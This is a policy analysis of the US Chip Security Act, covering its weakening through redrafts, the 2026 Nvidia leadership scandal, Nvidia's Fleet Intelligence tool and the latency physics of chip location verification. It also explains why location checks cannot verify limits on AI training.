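The FAA had foreseen part of this problem. In its 2002 rule, it warned that the consequences could be "catastrophic" if cabin crew could not reach an incapacitated pilot, so it required an emergency way into the cockpit. It also suggested that a flight attendant sit in the cockpit whenever a pilot left. American airlines generally did this, but many airlines elsewhere began only after the Germanwings crash.

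The main cause was probably a conflict between security and crew access, not haste. If cabin crew could always override the lock, a hijacker could force one of them to open the door. More time would not have removed this conflict, but it would have let people raise it before the rule was final. The FAA (2005) was still answering comments about access to the cockpit two years after airlines had installed the doors.

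Chips that need a license to keep running would have a similar conflict. If the licenses stopped coming, an emergency override would keep hospitals' chips running, but a company or government that wanted to train a forbidden model would try to use it too. Engineers could reduce this risk by limiting the override to less computing than a dangerous training run needs. But they would have to set that limit before the chips went into production, and training methods would keep improving afterward.

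## The Chip Security Act before and after the Nvidia scandal

The Chip Security Act would require a reliable way to check that nobody has diverted exported AI chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. Congress had not passed it by November 2026, when a scandal at Nvidia over chip smuggling and national security gave lawmakers a new reason to act. The scandal caused no deaths, unlike the disasters that preceded Congress's requirements for train control and stronger cockpit doors. Even so, the last senator whose approval the bill reportedly needed endorsed it three weeks after Nvidia's chief executive resigned.

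The scandal probably improved the bill's chances, but it doesn't seem to have strengthened the requirement. By then, lawmakers had already doubled two of the main deadlines and removed the part most relevant to limits on AI training.

### A bill about smuggling

The US government has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, but a smuggler can buy them in a country where they are legal and ship them to China. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) reported that tens of thousands of chips are smuggled this way each year. Officials know the address on the export license, but they have few ways to check whether a chip is still there.

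Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. License holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, that it had a new user or that someone had tampered with it. A week later, four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called on the government to explore location features on advanced chips.

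The chip industry opposed the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also argues against it, comparing the proposal to the Clipper chip and claiming that location checks would be unreliable at scale. The security worry is reasonable, because software that answers outside messages may contain a flaw that lets an attacker in. But unlike Clipper, a location check doesn't give the government a key to anyone's data.

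Nvidia's main public complaint was about remote "kill switches." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the bill does not ban them. It says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other powers unchanged.

On November 12, 2026, Newsroom America summarized an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the House sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. A summary of a report about a private conversation is not strong evidence, but the remark is consistent with Nvidia's earlier release of a tool that estimates where its chips are. If tracking is feasible, the remaining objections concern security, cost and lost sales. The remark also doesn't establish how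 well the tracking would work against a smuggler who tried to defeat it.

### How the requirement got weaker

The deadlines began to slip within ten weeks. A July 15 redraft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days. It also let companies use audits in place of electronic location checks.

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, the lead House sponsor, proposed adding a newer version to the annual defense bill. The table compares his text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with the two earlier versions.

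| Provision | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| What counts as one | Location verification | Location checks, audits or company certifications | Location checks, audits or company certifications |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Power to require them in the next two years | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "may" |
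| Study of ways to verify what chips compute | Yes | Apparently deleted | No |
| Location checks that need new hardware | Not ruled out | Not required | Not required |
| Waiver if foreign chips are a problem | None | Seven days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice to Congress |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version a House committee passed in March 2026 and points out that "shall" had become "may". Rehman has no legal training, but the texts support her reading. The original wording required the department to mandate a stronger mechanism if it found one appropriate, while the new wording lets it find a mechanism appropriate without requiring it.

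The new wording also turns the two-year limit from a deadline into something more like an expiry date. Because the power is now optional, a department that does not want to act can wait for the two years to run out. A later assessment might restart that period, since the bill requires a new one every year for three more years.

The June text is weaker than the March version in other ways. The March version required the department's final rule to include a duty to report chips that failed their checks, but under the June text the rule "may include" one. The basic requirement, which had applied "to the maximum extent practicable," applies in the June text only as far as it matches the department's recommendations to Congress.

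Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. She may be right, though 180 days was also very little time to consult the public and write a technical rule. The Federal Communications Commission took 25 months to settle the rules for the V-chip, so even a year would be fast.

### The latest possible dates

If the president signed the June text in mid-December 2026, the Commerce Department would have 210 days, until mid-July 2027, to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose. It would publish draft rules by mid-September and final ones by mid-December 2027, when the basic requirement would also be due. It could take until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and wait until December 2030 to require them.

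If the president signed Cotton's original text on the same day, the basic mechanism would be due in June 2027 and any stronger one by December 2029. If Congress had passed the original text in December 2025, those dates would have been June 2026 and December 2028. Together, the year's delay and the longer deadlines have pushed back the basic mechanism by 18 months and any stronger one by two years.

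Little of this delay is due to engineering. Transformer's article reports that developers had already demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100, yet up to 31 months could pass between the bill's introduction and its first requirement. The basic technology existed before any mandate from Congress, unlike train control, which railroads struggled to build after Congress had ordered it.

Even after December 2027, the law would not cover every chip abroad. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it to another country or a new user, so chips that reached their owners earlier would not be covered until the owners transferred them. If computing power abroad doubled every ten months and all new chips complied, 90% of it would be covered 33 months later, in September 2030.

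The June text also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not affect the chips a company uses to train any model there. Since the bill does not direct the department to require location checks that need new hardware, manufacturers could probably meet the basic requirement without redesigning anything. The bill would require some form of tracking, but not chips like flexHEGs, which could check compliance with a limit on training.

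Cotton's original text came closer to that purpose. It would have required the Commerce Department, working with the Defense Department, to examine "workload verification methods," or ways to check what a chip is computing. If Congress had passed it in December 2025, the results would have been due in December 2026. The government might have learned from the study which designs to fund and how easily an attacker could defeat them. Dropping the study probably spared the industry little, since the bill only asked for an assessment, and the government lost an inexpensive head start.

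### The scandal at Nvidia

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, after journalists reported allegations that he had had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, Alice Huang. The same day, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott asked him to testify on December 3 and threatened to subpoena him if he refused, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*.

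The questions about smuggling were older. Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations. The Justice Department was also examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang had helped smuggle products made by Super Micro, a large Nvidia customer, into China. Beijing rejected the espionage allegations, and Megaspeed said its business was lawful.

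Other investigators examined what Nvidia had known about the diversion of its chips. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether the company had misled investors about it. California's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether Nvidia or its chief executive had enabled China to obtain advanced chips or confidential information. Nvidia's board began its own investigation, led by independent directors.

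On November 23, before any of these investigations had ended, the board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang. Ma attributes the decision partly to pressure from President Trump and support from Silicon Valley leaders. The board cited input from senior levels of the US government and concluded that Huang's return "poses no national security risk." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return* reports that lawmakers from both parties criticized the decision, and that Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, asked for the basis of the board's conclusion. Several lawmakers thought the reinstatement made tighter controls on chip exports more urgent.

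The hearing took place on December 3, the same day that Political Wire reported Scott's endorsement of the bills restricting chip sales to China.

### What Congress had already done

Efforts to pass the bill began before the scandal. In August 2025, Huizenga tried to attach it to that year's defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but the amendment did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

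A smaller shock came a week before that vote, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the case gave the bill new urgency. It may have made the bill harder to oppose, but a week seems too short to explain the committee's agreement on a bill that members had been redrafting since the previous summer.

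In July, four months before Huang resigned, Chow reported that the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act were set to go into the Senate's version of the defense bill. The table shows the order of events.

| Date | The bill | Nvidia and politics |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sponsors introduce it in both chambers | – |
| August 2025 | Huizenga tries to add it to the defense bill | – |
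| March 2026 | House committee approves it | Prosecutors charge a Super Micro co-founder |
| July 2026 | Senate plans to add it to the defense bill | – |
| November 3 | – | Midterm elections |
| November 12 | – | Huang resigns |
| November 23 | – | Nvidia's board reinstates him |
| November 30 | – | Nvidia requires some foreign customers to use its tracking tool |
| December 3 | Scott signals support for the chip bills | Huang testifies |

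On December 4, Faisal wrote that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the final defense bill. These are presumably the three that Chow named in July. Faisal also cited a Bloomberg report that the final text was still to come, so as of December 5, 2026, it is not possible to confirm that the defense bill contains the Chip Security Act or to know which version negotiators chose.

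### Whether the scandal made the difference

The best evidence that the scandal mattered is the failure of the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. The act would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it as part of a defense bill in October 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. The Chip Security Act's inclusion in the Senate's version therefore didn't guarantee it a place in the final bill.

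By December 2026, Nvidia was much less able to lobby. Its chief executive had to publicly answer questions about smuggling, and Republicans who might have defended the company were criticizing it. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes many of them as ready to support tighter controls.

The timing of Scott's endorsement is suggestive, but the legislative calendar may partly explain it. Congress finishes the defense bill every December, so he would have had to take a position around then anyway. As far as the reporting shows, he had not publicly opposed the chip bills, and a chairman may stay quiet simply to keep some bargaining power.

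Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, and a new Congress takes office in January 2027. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then will die, so supporters in both parties had a reason to hurry. Voters' worries about AI may also have made lawmakers less willing to side with a chip company. The resignation came only nine days after the election, so its effect cannot be cleanly separated from the election's.

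The scandal therefore probably helped remove the last obstacles to a bill that already had broad support. Suppose the bill had a 50% chance of passing in December 2026 without the scandal and has an 85% chance with it. If it failed, the next defense bill would come a year later. The scandal would then have brought the law forward by an average of 0.35 × 12 months, or about four months. Both percentages are guesses, but even an increase from 0% to 100% would have brought the law forward by only a year, unless the bill would also have failed the next time.

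There is less evidence that the scandal changed what the bill would require. Lawmakers had settled on the longer deadlines and the word "may" months earlier. On November 18, six days after the resignation, Rehman thought it was probably too late to shorten the deadlines and urged Americans to press the Commerce Department to act early instead. If the final text restores the 180-day deadline or the word "shall," that would be good evidence that the scandal strengthened the mandate. Otherwise, the case will fit Kingdon's theory, in which a sudden policy window helps whatever proposal is ready.

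The bill's purpose also fits the scandal better than it fits a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it, chairman Brian Mast said he wanted confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Anger about smuggling can get a tracking requirement through Congress, but it gives legislators no particular reason to ask for chips that measure training, because an American company could do that training legally on chips it had bought legally.

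After the law passed, the Commerce Department would make most of the important choices. The Washington Examiner article mentions Axios reports alleging that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted a crackdown on chips reaching China through other countries. Whether or not the allegation is true, the law's effect would depend heavily on who holds his office, because many of its powers are optional. The assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due in December 2028, two years after the scandal and a month after the next presidential election, so a new administration might decide whether to require them.

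### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Nvidia moved faster than Congress. On November 30, 18 days after the resignation, it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) noted that Huang was due to testify that week, so the company had an obvious reason to hurry.

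Nvidia could act quickly because it had already introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as optional software for data center operators. Making it compulsory for some customers put a form of location checking into use more than a year before the bill's likely deadline. But a company can withdraw such a requirement whenever it chooses, which is one reason a law would still matter.

Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. A program on the customer's servers regularly collects telemetry, such as each GPU's temperature, power use, activity and errors, which operators can use to find chips that are overheating or about to fail. For location checks, the tool also requests a signed attestation from each GPU and measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

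The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the installed base. Scher and Thiergart estimated a "few million" AI chips for 2024. Even if that meant only two million, and nobody had bought any since, 100,000 would be 5% of them.

### Turning milliseconds into miles

Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in empty space, but only about 200 in glass fiber. The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most about 100 kilometers of distance:

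greatest distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an exporter's license allows a chip in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted "landmark" server there sends the chip a random number, which it must sign and return. If the reply takes three milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometers away. If a smuggler has taken it to Shenzhen in China, about 2,500 kilometers away, the reply will take at least 25 milliseconds.

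A smuggler with a faster connection, such as a chain of radio links, might return a reply sooner than ordinary fiber would allow. But even at the speed of light in empty space, the reply from Shenzhen would take about 17 milliseconds, and the server could safely reject any reply that took more than ten. The chip cannot prepare its answer in advance, because it doesn't have the random number until the server sends it.

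An owner can make a chip seem farther away, but not closer, by delaying its reply. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a certain place, but not that it is far from one. A slow reply may come from a smuggled chip or from a legitimate one on a bad network.

Real networks make the estimate less precise. Cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip take time to handle each message. For a chip 50 kilometers away, the signal needs half a millisecond. If the equipment adds two milliseconds, the server can conclude only that the chip is within 250 kilometers. It could subtract the usual two milliseconds, but then someone who found a way to answer faster could hide up to 200 kilometers of extra distance.

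Several servers can narrow down the chip's location. If two servers 300 kilometers apart each receive a reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers of both. That leaves an area about 100 kilometers wide and 265 kilometers long. More servers in other directions would shrink it further.

Voltgrid News gives the best accuracy of Nvidia's tool as 20 miles (32 kilometers). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of delay, so the tool could reach this accuracy only if nearly all other delay was accounted for. Most checks will probably be less precise, which would matter if a chip was in a data center just across the border from the country where it was allowed.

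A smuggler who cannot extract the chip's secret key is more likely to disconnect it from the internet than to fake its location, so the chip would stop responding to location checks. Chips that have not been smuggled also stop responding when they break or when technicians take them out for repair. If 1% of 100,000 chips were offline for such reasons, someone would have to account for 1,000 chips. The June text allows time for such repairs, but it also lets the department choose not to require any report when a check fails. That may be the most damaging of the late changes, because a missing response is the main sign of smuggling that location checks would produce.

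Audits could cover silent chips, but the bill provides only for "periodic" ones. Rehman objects that owners who know the date can prepare, and she would prefer inspections that are random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. A smuggler might struggle to bring thousands of chips back from China for an audit, but with a few months' warning he might borrow or buy substitutes, which could pass if the auditors did not compare serial numbers.

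### Why a location cannot verify a training limit

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s that all pass their location checks. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, the site could do 10^24 operations in 1.2 days, enough to reach the treaty's limit on new training runs. The checks measure how long a chip's reply takes to travel, which is the same whether the chip is training a model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle.

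Location checks don't identify the user either. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it, which is why the government wrote a separate rule on remote access. The checks also don't help with chips made in China, whose makers have no reason to design them to respond to an American server.

The telemetry comes closer to what a government would need, because it can show that thousands of chips are under heavy load at the same time. But as with other power readings, an owner can disguise training by slowing it down. The telemetry also passes through software on the owner's servers. A cloud company with nothing to hide may report it honestly, but a government training a model in secret could alter the data or run its chips without the software.

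The readings, even if accurate, would go to an American manufacturer. China would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's word that American companies had stopped training, and just as reluctant to let Nvidia monitor Chinese sites. Inspectors from both countries would need access to the readings and a way to check that nobody had changed them, which would require much of the secure hardware the bill leaves out.

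Tracking could still save time if governments later agreed on a limit. MIRI's draft treaty depends on a register of existing chips, and officials would find those chips faster if they already had serial numbers and recent locations. The June text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory, partly because it could help inspectors verify a treaty. But the bill exempts chips in the United States, so the record would omit the American data centers that China would most want to check.
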